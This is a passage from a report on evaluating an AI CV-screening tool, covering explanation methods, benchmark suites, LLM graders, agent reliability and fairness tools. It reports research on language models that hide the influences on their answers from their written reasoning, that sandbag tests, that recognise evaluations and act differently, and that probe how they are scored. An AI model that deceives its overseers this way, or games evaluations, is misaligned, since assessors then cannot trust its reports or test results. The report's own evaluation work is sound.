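Lundberg and Lee proved that, among methods that add up the features' effects, only Shapley values have all three of these properties: the shares sum to the full change in the model's output, a missing feature gets no share, and a feature's share never falls if the model changes so that the feature contributes at least as much in every combination. Twenty features have more than a million combinations, so calculating the shares exactly takes a lot of computation, and SHAP usually estimates them.

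The proof doesn't define what it means for a feature to be absent. The software has to replace the feature with something, usually a value from a reference case called the baseline. The example above used an applicant with neither the experience nor the certificate. If the baseline is instead an applicant with the same experience but no certificate, replacing the experience changes nothing, so the certificate's share is 0.4 and the experience's share is zero. The CV and the tool haven't changed, but a reader would conclude that experience didn't matter.

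According to *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), data in tables rarely have a neutral reference point, and the choice between zero, the mean and the median can fundamentally change the attributions. Using a sample of people as the baseline doesn't avoid the problem, because a different sample can produce a different explanation of the same case (*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, 2026).

The best baseline depends on what the explanation is for. US lenders must tell rejected applicants the principal reasons for the decision, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed choosing those reasons with Shapley values. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) argues that the baseline should be close to the approval threshold, because rejected applicants need to know where they fell short of qualifying. The bank's procedure allows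 such a baseline, but its published example used a much stronger applicant, at the 75th percentile in the favourable direction on every measure. By the same reasoning, an employer could compare a rejected applicant with the lowest-ranked person who got an interview.

Even with a sensible baseline, Shapley values may not give applicants the information they need. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds any alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 points each to the short history and heavy credit use, so a notice with room for two reasons lists missed payments and inquiries. Correcting either of the unlisted factors would remove all 4 points. If the record of credit use was wrong, the notice would give the applicant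 no reason to check it.

### How software scores an explanation

Because explanations of the same output can differ, researchers have developed automatic scores for them. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) reports that one toolkit, Quantus, offers more than 30. Four common types are:

| Type | What the software does | How a bad explanation can pass |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Deletes the features that the explanation ranks highest, or keeps only those, and measures the change in output | The deletion itself may disturb the model |
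| Stability | Alters the input slightly and measures how much the explanation changes | An explanation that never changes gets a perfect score |
| Complexity | Measures whether a few features have most of the attribution | A short explanation can leave out real reasons |
| Randomisation | Scrambles what the model has learned and checks that the explanation changes | An explanation can change and still be wrong |

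An explanation that attributed every rejection to the applicant's postcode would be perfectly stable and very simple, even if the model ignored postcodes. Of the four types of score, only faithfulness scores directly compare the explanation with how the model responds to the highlighted features, and even these can give conflicting results.

Two tests of the same explanations can disagree about which is better. One test deletes the feature an explanation names, and the other keeps that feature and deletes the rest. Suppose a CV starts from a score of 0.3 and gains 0.4 for at least one of two equivalent language certificates and 0.1 for experience. An applicant with all three items scores 0.8. One explanation names the first certificate as the main reason, and another names the experience. Deleting the first certificate leaves the score at 0.8 because the second still counts, while deleting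 the experience lowers it to 0.7, so the first test favors the experience. The second test favors the certificate, because a CV with only the first certificate scores 0.7 and one with only the experience scores 0.4.

Shanklin and colleagues prove that three established faithfulness scores, including both of these, can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that this isn't measurement error. For example, the explanation "The main reason was the certificate" could mean that the system's output depends on the certificate or that the certificate is enough to support the output. Requiring an explanation to be faithful doesn't settle which meaning is intended. An assessor should therefore decide what an explanation is supposed to tell its reader before choosing a faithfulness score.

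Software can also delete features one by one in order of importance and plot the falling output, then restore them in the same order and plot the rise. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) subtracts the area under the deletion curve from the area under the insertion curve. A large difference means the top-ranked features have a strong effect on the output.

The method of deletion can also affect the result. *ICE* (2026) tested explanations based on a language model's attention weights, which are internal numbers that determine how much the model draws on each word. For a Llama 3.2 model on one dataset, the explanations had a win rate of 86.4% when the software deleted words, but 42.6% when it filled the gaps with retrieved text. The first result counts as faithful on the paper's scale and the second as worse than chance. For a Qwen model on the same data, both methods gave about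 77%. An assessor who tries only one method can't tell whether the result depends on that choice.

### Why no score is a ground truth

An assessor can't properly check an attribution without knowing the true importance of each feature, which nobody knows for most complex models. *XAI-Units* (2025) concludes that the scores therefore usually give only a rough comparison between methods, not a measure of absolute quality. Very simple models are an exception. Ribeiro and colleagues trained models that used at most ten features for any case, and LIME recovered more than 90% of those features. This result doesn't show how LIME performs on a large language model.

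Deletion tests can also mislead because a CV with random words missing looks unlike anything the model saw in training. The score may fall because the text is strange rather than because relevant information is gone. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) describes an experiment in which Poppi and colleagues used existing image metrics to score a deliberately absurd explanation called Fake-CAM, which outscored leading methods.

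Randomisation checks test only whether an explanation depends on what a model has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) used them in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test methods that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a model. In one check, they replaced the model's learned parameters with random values, layer by layer. In the other, they shuffled the labels in the training data, so that a picture of a shirt might be labelled "shoe", and trained a new model to memorise them. If an explanation stays the same after either change, the method fails the check.

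Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM failed because their pictures hardly changed even when all the model's parameters were random. The pictures also resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a model. Plain gradients and GradCAM passed. Integrated gradients fell in between because the signs of its attributions became unrelated to the originals after randomisation, but the outline of a bird remained visible, so somebody judging by eye could have missed the change.

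*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the parameter test depends on the data. In specially designed tasks with several objects in each image, guided backpropagation, which had failed earlier, passed as well. A failed check is a good reason to investigate, but an assessor should repeat the check on the kind of task the model will perform.

### Whether the scores agree

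*DocXEval* (Saifullah, Dembinsky et al., 2026) is the most relevant recent comparison for a CV tool because it concerns models that read documents using their text, layout and appearance. It applied 13 explanation methods to four models on eight datasets and calculated 17 metrics. Several faithfulness metrics, including ones based on deleting and on keeping features, ranked the methods similarly. Two others, infidelity and monotonicity, did not correlate with the rest. Neither helped to choose between methods, because monotonicity was usually zero and infidelity was nearly the same for almost every method.

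The metrics agreed more than in earlier results. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) summarises work by Tomsett and colleagues in which the method ranked highest by one metric was often ranked lowest by another. But agreement doesn't show that the metrics are right, because many of them remove features in the same way and could share the same error. In the document study, occlusion, which also works by covering parts of the input, scored as the most faithful method overall. The metrics used the same replacement values as the explanation methods, so the test may have favoured occlusion.

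Agreement between scores can also depend on how researchers combine their data. *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) compared a new score with five established ones. The new score's correlation with infidelity was only 0.12 across all datasets and models together, but 0.43 within a single dataset and model, which is where someone would choose between explanation methods.

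A vendor with 30 metrics to choose from could easily report the one that makes its explanations look best. An employer should ask for results on several metrics chosen before the test, along with the baseline and deletion method used.

### How practitioners handle disagreement

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (Krishna, Han et al., 2022) reports interviews with 25 data scientists who regularly used explanation tools. Twenty-two almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. The interviewees mostly cared about whether the methods picked the same top features, in the same order and with the same direction of effect.

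The researchers then compared six methods on four datasets. They measured, for example, what fraction of one method's top features also appeared in another's, so two lists of five with three features in common would score 0.6. Agreement varied a lot by type of data. On news articles, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than 10% of their top 11 words. On images divided into large patches, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.90. But for individual pixels, the correlation between two gradient-based methods was 0.001.

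In a separate study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations for the same prediction by a model trained on COMPAS data. When participants saw a disagreement and SHAP was one of the options, they chose it 67% of the time. A third of their reasons concerned the method's general merits, such as its theory or how recent it was, and about another third were that one explanation matched their intuition.

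The study's most quoted result is that 86% of participants had no principled way to resolve disagreements, but this figure covers only the 14 who said they had encountered the problem in their own work. Seven of them used personal rules of thumb, five didn't know what to do, and two suggested measuring faithfulness. The result is good evidence that the problem puzzles people who know the tools, but not a reliable estimate for the profession.

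Intuition seems to be a poor way to choose between conflicting explanations. *ICE* measured both how faithful explanations were and how much they overlapped with the words people would have chosen, and found essentially no correlation between the two in any of three language models. If the CV tool is biased, the faithful explanation may well look wrong.

### How users misread explanations

In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) studied whether data scientists could use explanations to find problems. They prepared census data on income with several common faults and gave it to 11 data scientists at a large technology company. Each participant also received a trained model and either SHAP or a generalised additive model (GAM), a type of model simple enough to display directly as a set of charts.

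To create one of the faults, the researchers changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. This produced an obvious spike in the charts, but only four of the 11 participants questioned it. Another said the explanation "clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants found 2.5 of the exercise's six issues, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

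The researchers then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but they rated it about as ready for deployment as the others did. Only 5.6% of all respondents accurately described what the score axis meant in explanations of single predictions, and 55% didn't understand it at all.

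In the study, GAM users read their charts more accurately than SHAP users, and people with more machine-learning experience were more cautious about deployment. Design and training therefore help. The exercises were short and used unfamiliar data, so people who know a system well may notice more. But a recruiter would usually have less training than anyone in the study.

Explanations can also be manipulated to hide problems in the model, so an assessor shouldn't rely on ones that only the vendor can produce.

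### Written reasoning from language models

A CV tool built on a language model can also generate a written explanation of its score. A paragraph about an applicant's experience is much easier to read than a list of Shapley values. But the model generates that paragraph in the same way as any other text, so it may not describe what determined the score.

*A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) reviews seven ways to test whether an explanation reflects how the model reached its answer. One is to insert words into the input and see whether the answer changes without the explanation mentioning them. Another is to check whether the explanation helps somebody predict the model's output. Four tests alter the model's step-by-step reasoning by cutting it short, adding mistakes, paraphrasing it or replacing it with filler. If the answer stays the same after the reasoning is cut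 short or corrupted, the model probably didn't depend on that reasoning. The seventh uses SHAP to compare the input words that influenced the answer with those that influenced the explanation.

Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) used a version of the insertion test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a note that a professor favoured a particular answer, and looked at cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. The rates may be different for the several generations of models released since.

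*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested language models on hiring decisions. When realistic details such as a company description and a strict selection quota were added, interview rates differed by up to 12% between racial groups or between men and women. Models could also infer an applicant's group from clues such as the college attended, and the resulting bias didn't show in their written reasoning.

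An employer therefore can't conclude that the CV tool is unbiased by reading its explanations, however sensible they sound. The paired-CV test is better evidence because it compares scores directly instead of relying on those explanations.

### Finding faults

Defenders of explanation tools can accept most of this and still argue that the tools help find faults. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) treats explanations as signals to use alongside other ways of debugging and validating a model.

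In an early demonstration of LIME, Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad model to distinguish wolves from huskies, using photos in which only the wolves had snow behind them. They showed 10 of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had studied machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the model and 12 mentioned snow as a possible factor. After seeing LIME's explanations, which highlighted the snow, 3 trusted the model and 25 mentioned snow.

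The researchers were testing their own method on a fault that is easy to see in a picture, and seeing the same photos a second time may itself have helped the students. In a more realistic example from the same paper, a model classified online posts as being about Christianity or atheism. It was 94% accurate on its test data, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" in the message headers. Its accuracy was only 57% on ordinary websites about the two subjects. After the researchers removed many of the misleading words and retrained the model, its accuracy on those websites rose to 69%, although it scored lower on the original test.

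In both cases, people could check the suspected fault without trusting the explanation. An assessor of the CV tool can do the same. If LIME highlights the name of a women's college in a low-scoring CV, the assessor can replace it with the name of a comparable mixed college and rescore the CV. If the score rises consistently across a few hundred such pairs, the vendor has a fault to fix, even if LIME's explanations of those CVs were otherwise wrong. The assessor still has to run the paired tests if LIME highlights nothing suspicious.

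## Automated test suites for language models and agents

The paired-CV test is a simple benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test items with a rule for scoring the responses. A test suite combines many benchmarks, so an assessor can check a language model against several requirements in one run.

Suppose the criterion is that an applicant's first name must not affect their score. A benchmark turns this into a number in four steps:

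1. Its designer writes the prompts, here 200 pairs of CVs that differ only in the first name.
2. Software sends each CV to the model and records the response.
3. A grader passes each pair whose two scores differ by no more than one point.
4. The software averages the results. If 180 pairs pass, the score is 90%.

The score depends on choices made at every step. For example, a tolerance of two points might raise it to 97%. The average also wouldn't show whether all 20 failures involved names from one ethnic group. With only 200 pairs, the score has a margin of error of about four percentage points either way.

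### COMPL-AI

The COMPL-AI suite applies this procedure to the AI Act. Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (*COMPL-AI Framework*, 2024) collected the legal duties under each of six principles in the Act, restated them as technical requirements for a language model, and then looked for existing benchmarks to measure them. For example, the Act requires high-risk systems to be robust, so the suite misspells and paraphrases questions and checks whether the model still answers correctly.

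| Technical requirement | What the 2024 suite measured |
|---|---|
| Robustness and predictability | Whether answers survive misspelling, dialect and paraphrase, and are consistent with one another |
| Resilience to cyberattack | Whether hand-written attack prompts make the model break its rules or reveal its instructions |
| Interpretability | Whether the model's confidence matches how often it is right |
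| Disclosure of AI | The share of 74 scenarios in which the model correctly denies being human |
| Absence of bias | Prejudiced answers, and differences in how the model writes about different groups |
| Absence of discrimination | Whether a person's sex changes the model's judgement of their income, and whether recommendations differ between groups |
| Copyright | Whether the model can reproduce passages from certain copyrighted books |
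| Privacy | Whether the model can supply personal details, such as the email address that belongs to a name |

Some of these measures only loosely match the requirements they are meant to test. The Act requires that the people who deploy a high-risk system be able to interpret its output. For this requirement, the suite measures calibration, which is whether a model that is 80% confident is right 80% of the time. A recruiter using a well-calibrated CV-screening tool could still have no idea why it ranked an applicant low. Guldimann and colleagues acknowledge that calibration covers only part of interpretability.

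The suite couldn't test some requirements. No adequate tool was found for measuring how well a language model's output can be explained. Corrigibility, here meaning how easily people can correct or reverse an outcome, had no clear technical definition and depends heavily on the system around the model. Human oversight produced no technical requirement for the model itself. The suite included a test for the suitability of training data, but it couldn't be run because the models' developers hadn't released the data.

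Other tests ran but gave every model the same score. Every model got a perfect score for privacy because the test failed to detect memorised personal data in any of them. Without the training data, the testers had to guess whose details a model might have memorised. Every model scored zero for traceability because none had a built-in watermark to identify its text as machine-generated.

Guldimann and colleagues tested 12 models from 2023 and 2024, so the scores no longer show how good the available models are. They do show that an average can hide large differences between models. Scores for technical robustness and safety ranged from 0.40 to 0.83, but overall scores only ranged from 0.72 to 0.84. The suite gives each principle equal weight, and every model scored at least 0.99 for privacy and data governance and 0.96 for societal and environmental well-being. These two principles contributed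 almost 0.4 to every model's overall score, although the privacy tests barely tested anything.

ETH Zurich, INSAIT and LatticeFlow AI are rebuilding their *COMPL-AI* suite. In March 2026, its software page listed 27 benchmarks under nine headings. A third of the benchmarks measured general capabilities, such as mathematics and coding, and none was listed for privacy, copyright, explainability or corrigibility. The new version runs some of the old benchmarks differently, so the developers warn against comparing scores between versions.

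The CV vendor could run COMPL-AI on its licensed language model to learn something about the model's robustness and bias. But the suite tests a model in isolation, so it wouldn't detect garbled text extraction or a recruiter who never questions a ranking. Guldimann and colleagues also say that nobody can judge legal compliance from a score until official standards define what compliance requires.

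### AILuminate

AILuminate covers fewer properties than COMPL-AI but tests them with many more prompts. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium of companies and research organisations, designed it to test whether chat systems give hazardous responses in 12 categories. The safety benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts per language. Half are public, for practice, and the rest are private, which makes it harder for a developer to train a model on the official test. According to MLCommons' *The Widening Gap Between AI Safety and AI Security*, the consortium had tested 109 models by May 2026.

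Software sends the prompts to the system, and a group of evaluator models decides which responses violate a written standard. All the grades except the highest depend on how the system compares with a reference. If the reference system gave violating responses 2% of the time, the scale would work like this:

| Grade | Rule | Violating responses in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference rate | More than 6% |
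| Fair | More than 1.5 times, up to 3 times | 3% to 6% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times | 1% to 3% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times | Less than 1% |
| Excellent | Less than 0.1% of all responses | Less than 0.1% |

In this example, a system could give more than 100 violating responses to 12,000 prompts and still be rated "Very Good". A "Good" rating means the system is roughly as safe as the reference, which may not be safe enough for a particular use.

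The benchmark also has a narrow scope. Each test consists of one prompt and one response, so MLCommons excludes hazards that take longer or repeated interactions to assess, which it says include bias. The CV vendor could truthfully advertise a "Very Good" safety grade for its language model, but the grade would be no evidence that the tool treats applicants fairly.

MLCommons warns that systems which perform well in normal use can fail under deliberate attack. It has a separate benchmark for jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. But the benchmark is still a draft, and its report doesn't identify the models tested, so a buyer can't use it to compare suppliers.

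### Language models as graders

A program can grade a multiple-choice answer by checking whether it matches the correct one. Free text, such as a rejection letter, is harder to grade. Many benchmarks therefore give the response to another language model, along with instructions on what counts as a pass. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used a language model as a grader for at least some items, while 81.3% used exact matching.

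An assessor can check whether such a grader is reliable by having people grade a sample of the same responses. Bean and colleagues similarly checked a language model that helped choose articles for their review. Its F1 score was 84% on 50 articles that people had also labelled. This score combines the share of relevant articles the model found with the share of its selections that were relevant.

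People don't always agree with each other either. Two experts reviewed each of 46 benchmark papers, and their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This figure can't be compared directly with the model's, because the experts answered much harder questions. An assessor who wants to know whether a grader agrees with people should first measure how well the people agree with each other.

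When violations are rare, an automated grader can judge almost every response correctly and still get the violation rate badly wrong. Suppose a model gives 12,000 responses, of which 60 (0.5%) break the rules. The grader catches 54 of these but also flags about 119 (1%) of the 11,940 harmless responses. It has graded about 99% of the responses correctly, but it reports about 173 violations (1.4%), nearly three times the true rate.

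AILuminate's top grade requires an especially accurate evaluator. If the evaluator wrongly flags more than one in 1,000 harmless responses, even a flawless system will miss the 0.1% target unless the testers correct for the error. MLCommons acknowledges that automatic evaluation adds noise to its results. Using several evaluator models can cancel out mistakes that only one of them makes, but not mistakes they share.

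A grader can also be biased towards qualities unrelated to the criterion, such as length or a confident tone. The assessor can check for this with another paired test, in which the grader scores the same answer with and without padding. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that the ranking of agents can change with the grader, so it would be sensible to repeat at least part of the grading with a different model.

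### Construct validity

A benchmark can be graded perfectly and still measure the wrong thing. Construct validity is the extent to which a test measures the property it is named after. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025) reviews about 100 studies critical of benchmarks, from several disciplines, and lists poor construct validity as one of nine groups of problems. Others include poor documentation, narrow coverage, commercial pressure, and benchmarks that become too easy for new models.

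In one of the review's examples, a model seemed good at detecting collapsed lungs in X-rays because it was detecting chest drains, which doctors use to treat the condition. Its performance fell by more than 20% when researchers removed the images that showed drains. A CV-screening benchmark could fail in a similar way. If most of the successful applicants in the test data had come through one recruitment agency, a model could score well by recognising the agency's template.

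A model may also have seen the test questions during training. In 2023, Narayanan and Kapoor found that GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published before 5 September 2021, but none published later. The model had probably memorised the older answers. Eriksson and colleagues cite a later study in which only 9 of 30 models came with information about how much their training data overlapped with the test data.

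Safety benchmarks can also unintentionally measure general ability. Ren and colleagues found that scores on many widely used benchmarks rise with a model's general capabilities. A developer could therefore present an ordinary capability improvement as progress on safety, a practice the researchers call "safetywashing".

Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks can't be the main source of the assurances policymakers want. That seems right, but their review can't show how common problems with benchmarks are, because they looked specifically for criticism by following citations from well-known critical papers.

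The review by Bean and colleagues is better suited to that question. They searched 46,114 papers from six major conferences for the word "benchmark" together with "LLM" or "language model" and found 2,189 matches. Automated screening and manual checks reduced these to 445 papers, which 29 experts assessed. For each benchmark, the experts recorded what it was supposed to measure, its tasks, its scoring method, and what its developers claimed about the results.

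Of the 445 papers:

- 78.2% defined the property they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 53.4% presented evidence of construct validity.
- 31.2% compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting.
- 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The last figure means that many published differences between models could be due to chance. For example, if two models score 80% and 83% on 200 questions, the margin of error on each score is more than five points.

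These counts cover papers published up to 2024, and only 8.1% of the benchmarks were about alignment, the category that includes properties such as harmlessness. The counts therefore describe benchmarks in general better than they describe trustworthiness tests. Bean and colleagues note that alignment benchmarks often target properties with contested definitions, so that problem may well be worse among them.

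### Whether a bias benchmark predicts bias

BBQ is one of the best-known bias benchmarks, and one of only two that the current version of COMPL-AI lists under bias. It gives a model a short passage about people from different groups, followed by a question. In an invented example, a man and a woman both apply for an engineering job, and the question is which one was unqualified. The correct answer is that the passage doesn't give enough information to tell. Other versions of a passage contain the answer, and the model has to find it even if it contradicts a stereotype.

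A model can therefore score well because it isn't prejudiced or because it reads carefully. To see which matters more, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. If two benchmarks measure the same property, they should generally rank models similarly. But the ranking by BBQ accuracy was closer to the rankings on reasoning benchmarks than to those on other bias benchmarks.

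This doesn't prove that BBQ is at fault, because the other bias benchmarks could be invalid or could measure different kinds of bias. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often agreed only weakly, which makes either explanation plausible. Buyers still face a serious problem, because BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result that companies report when they release a model.

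Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks with each other rather than with behaviour in use. A direct test would have perhaps twenty models with different BBQ scores rank the same CVs, then check whether the models with better scores had smaller gaps between groups. In Karvonen and Marks's hiring experiments, bias appeared once the prompts included realistic details, which suggests that the relationship could be weak. Until somebody runs the direct test on models like the CV vendor's, a good BBQ score is weak evidence that the tool ranks people fairly, so the vendor should measure the gaps between groups in the tool's own rankings.

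### What agents change

An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser or an email account. The CV tool would become an agent if it also wrote to applicants and booked interviews. An assessor would then have to examine what it did as well as what it wrote, because it could write a polite closing message even if it had invited the wrong people.

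Language models may behave less safely as agents than as chatbots. The UK AI Security Institute reports on an international exercise in which two unnamed models acted as agents in several languages. Their best pass rates for any combination of model and risk were only 60–70%, compared with about 99% in an earlier exercise on conversation. The comparison is rough because the two exercises used different models, topics and amounts of data.

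An agent's score also depends on its surroundings. A booking agent that works with one calendar program might fail with another, or book the same applicant twice when the program returns an error. The result therefore applies to the tested combination of model, tools and instructions.

Results can also vary between runs of the same task. Suppose two agents each succeed in 60% of runs. One always completes the same 60% of tasks and fails the rest, while the other has a 60% chance of success on every task. If the assessor requires three successes in a row on each task, the first agent still scores 60%, but the second scores about 22% (0.6³). An employer could use the first agent for the tasks it is known to handle, but couldn't rely on the second for any task.

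*VIALS-AA* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) tested each model three times on 161 tasks on scientific images. Gemini 4 Carbon scored highest, solving 103 tasks (64%) in all three runs, while GPT-6 Astra solved 101 in all three. Models solved similar numbers of tasks at least once, but the top scorers were much more consistent. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol had nearly the same score, though Sonnet used its tools 3.6 times as often per task. *VIALS-AA* tests capability, but the same method would work for testing whether a model follows a privacy or safety rule.

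Rabanser and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, derive four dimensions of reliability from the practice of safety-critical engineering. For a CV agent, an assessor could measure them like this:

| Dimension | Question | Possible test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent behave the same way when conditions are identical? | Give it the same folder of CVs ten times and compare the invitations |
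| Robustness | Does it cope when conditions change? | Reword the instructions, change the file format or make the calendar fail |
| Predictability | Can it recognise when it is likely to fail? | Check whether it asks for help on the cases it gets wrong |
| Safety | How severe are the consequences when it fails? | Record the harm from each failure as well as the number of failures |

Rabanser and colleagues argue that a more capable agent isn't necessarily more reliable, so assessors need to measure capability and reliability separately. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* suggests also checking whether people can recover from an agent's mistakes when it acts on the outside world. People can easily correct a wrong ranking before anyone sees it, but they can't take back a rejection email after the agent sends it.

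The safety dimension matters because an average success rate counts all failures equally. Most agent failures are harmless, but a few can be catastrophic. Suppose one agent makes a small formatting error in 5 of 100 runs, and another sends rejections to the whole shortlist in 1 of 100. The second agent looks better by success rate, at 99% against 95%.

Rare failures are also hard to find by testing. If an agent has a 1% chance of a serious failure in each run, there is still about a 5% chance that 300 test runs will all be clean. In general, *n* clean runs rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above roughly 3/*n*. An assessor would need about 30,000 clean runs to show that an agent wrongly rejects a whole shortlist less than once in 10,000 runs. Few employers could afford that many tests, which is one reason to keep monitoring an agent after deployment and to limit what it can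 do without approval.

If one agent is better at reading CVs and another at booking interviews, their ranking can also depend on the mix of tasks the assessor chooses. An employer should therefore ask for results on each type of task it plans to delegate.

### Models that recognise a test

All these results depend on the assumption that a model behaves in tests as it does in use. But test prompts are often shorter and tidier than real ones, and some resemble published benchmarks. A model that notices these clues could behave more cautiously during the test than it would in real use. It could also hide an ability, which researchers call sandbagging.

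Eriksson and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment in which van der Weij and colleagues used prompts to make models underperform on tests of dangerous capabilities while maintaining their scores on harmless tests. The researchers were also able to train models to hide particular abilities or aim for a chosen score. The experiment shows that models can underperform selectively, but not how often they do so without being told to. Newer models may behave differently. METR, an independent evaluator, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that agents in a security evaluation seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

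As with the hints in the earlier experiments, a model may not mention signs of a test in its written reasoning, so comparing its behaviour in two settings is more informative. The assessor could give the CV tool one set of paired CVs in an obvious test and mix a similar set into an ordinary folder of applications. If changing the name alters the score in 1% of pairs in the obvious test but 8% in the ordinary folder, the first figure is a poor guide to how the tool treats real applicants. The hidden pairs need to look like real CVs, with the same messy formatting and gaps, and the employer must remove them before anyone schedules interviews.

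## Semi-automated methods

A semi-automated assessment of the CV tool might slip paired CVs into its work every night and calculate the differences in score, while a person decides how large a difference is acceptable. People can enter such an assessment at five points:

| Decision | Example | What the software does | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Sharma and Wehrheim's fairness tester | Searches for inputs that break a rule | What the rule is |
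| Metrics | FairHIL, a fairness display for bank staff | Calculates metrics and shows them beside the data | Which metrics to use |
| Thresholds | The model monitor in Amazon SageMaker, a platform for building models | Watches live data and predictions for changes | How large a change triggers an alert |
| Interpretation | A comparison of mortgage algorithms | Calculates how well each algorithm meets competing goals | Which trade-off to accept |
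| Release | TAIP, a proposed cycle for continuous assessment | Combines test results into a red, amber or green status | Whether to deploy, keep or withdraw the system |

Software often comes with default settings for these decisions. SageMaker's monitor can check for bias every day unattended, but McCormack and Bendechache point out that people still have to set its parameters and interpret its output.

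### Choosing metrics and changing weights

Bank staff can use FairHIL to look for unfairness in past loan decisions, or in a model trained on them. Nakao, Strappelli and colleagues (2022) designed this prototype, which they describe in *Towards Responsible AI*, after workshops with six loan officers and six data scientists at a bank in Italy. Its main display is a graph of loan application features, such as age and income, with lines showing which seem to affect others. A user can click a feature to see how approval rates vary with it, combine features to examine a smaller group, or compare a rejected application with a similar approved one.

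Data scientists could choose from five fairness metrics. The designers made the interface simpler and easier for loan officers to use by choosing one metric for them, the difference in approval rates between groups.

FairHIL also lets users build new metrics. In one-hour trials, four of eight loan officers and seven of nine data scientists said they would use this feature. The officers wanted to define affordability so they could check whether everyone who could afford a loan had the same chance of getting one. Similarly, a recruiter could define a measure that no general toolkit would contain, such as whether an applicant meets the job's essential requirements.

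Four of the eight loan officers in the trials also had trouble with the idea of a sensitive feature, and both groups wanted more guidance on which metrics to select. The researchers chose not to measure whether participants judged fairness correctly, because they considered it too subjective. The trials therefore show that bank staff liked the display, but don't show whether they would find bias with it.

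FairHIL displays the weights of features but does not let users change them, and its designers left changes to the model out of scope. McCormack and Bendechache mistakenly write that users can adjust the weights and retrain the model until they are satisfied. In *Towards Involving End-users in Interactive Human-in-the-loop AI Fairness*, Nakao, Stumpf and colleagues (2022) tested a related prototype that let people suggest new weights. The 388 online participants needed no expertise in lending or AI, though most had some experience of programming, statistics or AI.

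A simple model trained on a bank's loan decisions approved foreign applicants at only 0.718 times the rate for citizens, compared with 0.854 in the bank's own decisions. Participants had 20 minutes to explore 300 applications, mark decisions as fair or unfair, and drag bars to change how much each feature counted. Pooling their suggested weights raised the ratio to 0.814, just above the four-fifths mark. When the suggestions were considered individually, 115 of the 230 participants who suggested changes raised the ratio and 115 lowered it.

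Even the pooled result is weaker than it looks. The researchers applied suggestions only to the applications for which participants had made them, so two applicants with identical details could receive different scores. They also report no accuracy figures for the changed models. Participants who raised the ratio did not differ significantly from those who lowered it in the weight they gave nationality, but they did differ on other features, such as credit risk and type of loan, so some may have improved the ratio by accident. The prototype couldn't show participants the effect of their changes, and it seems clear that this should be fixed before an employer lets recruiters adjust a CV tool in this way.

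The study also looked for cultural differences, using psychologist Geert Hofstede's framework, which scores countries on six dimensions. Participants from countries with high "uncertainty avoidance" (a low tolerance for ambiguity) marked an average of 7.4 decisions as unfair, compared with 4.5 for the others. An employer that hires in several countries therefore has some reason to consult more than one office about what is fair. But 345 of the participants came from Europe, and a country's average score is a poor guide to any one person's views. Because the study made many comparisons across the six dimensions, some of the differences may also be due to chance.

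### Mapping trade-offs in mortgage lending

In *Algorithmic Fairness in Mortgage Lending*, Lee and Floridi (2020) compared algorithms by their trade-offs because they doubted that a fixed fairness metric could identify the best one.

Their main reason is that lending records can't separate the risk of default from the effects of race. The records may overstate the risk of lending to Black borrowers, because lenders have marketed less in their neighbourhoods and never learn whether rejected applicants would have repaid. The records may also understate it, if discrimination at work makes Black borrowers' incomes less stable. A metric calculated from these records can't show which error is larger.

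Samad, Akinwumi and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms*, divide the method into four steps:

1. People define the objectives in measurable terms, such as wider access to loans and less harm to minority borrowers.
2. Software trains several algorithms and calculates how well each one meets the objectives.
3. Analysts look for features that could stand in for race.
4. Software plots the objectives against each other, and people choose an algorithm.

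For the CV tool, the vendor might compare four versions, with invented results like these:

| Version | Suitable people among 100 selected | Selection-rate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 0.60 |
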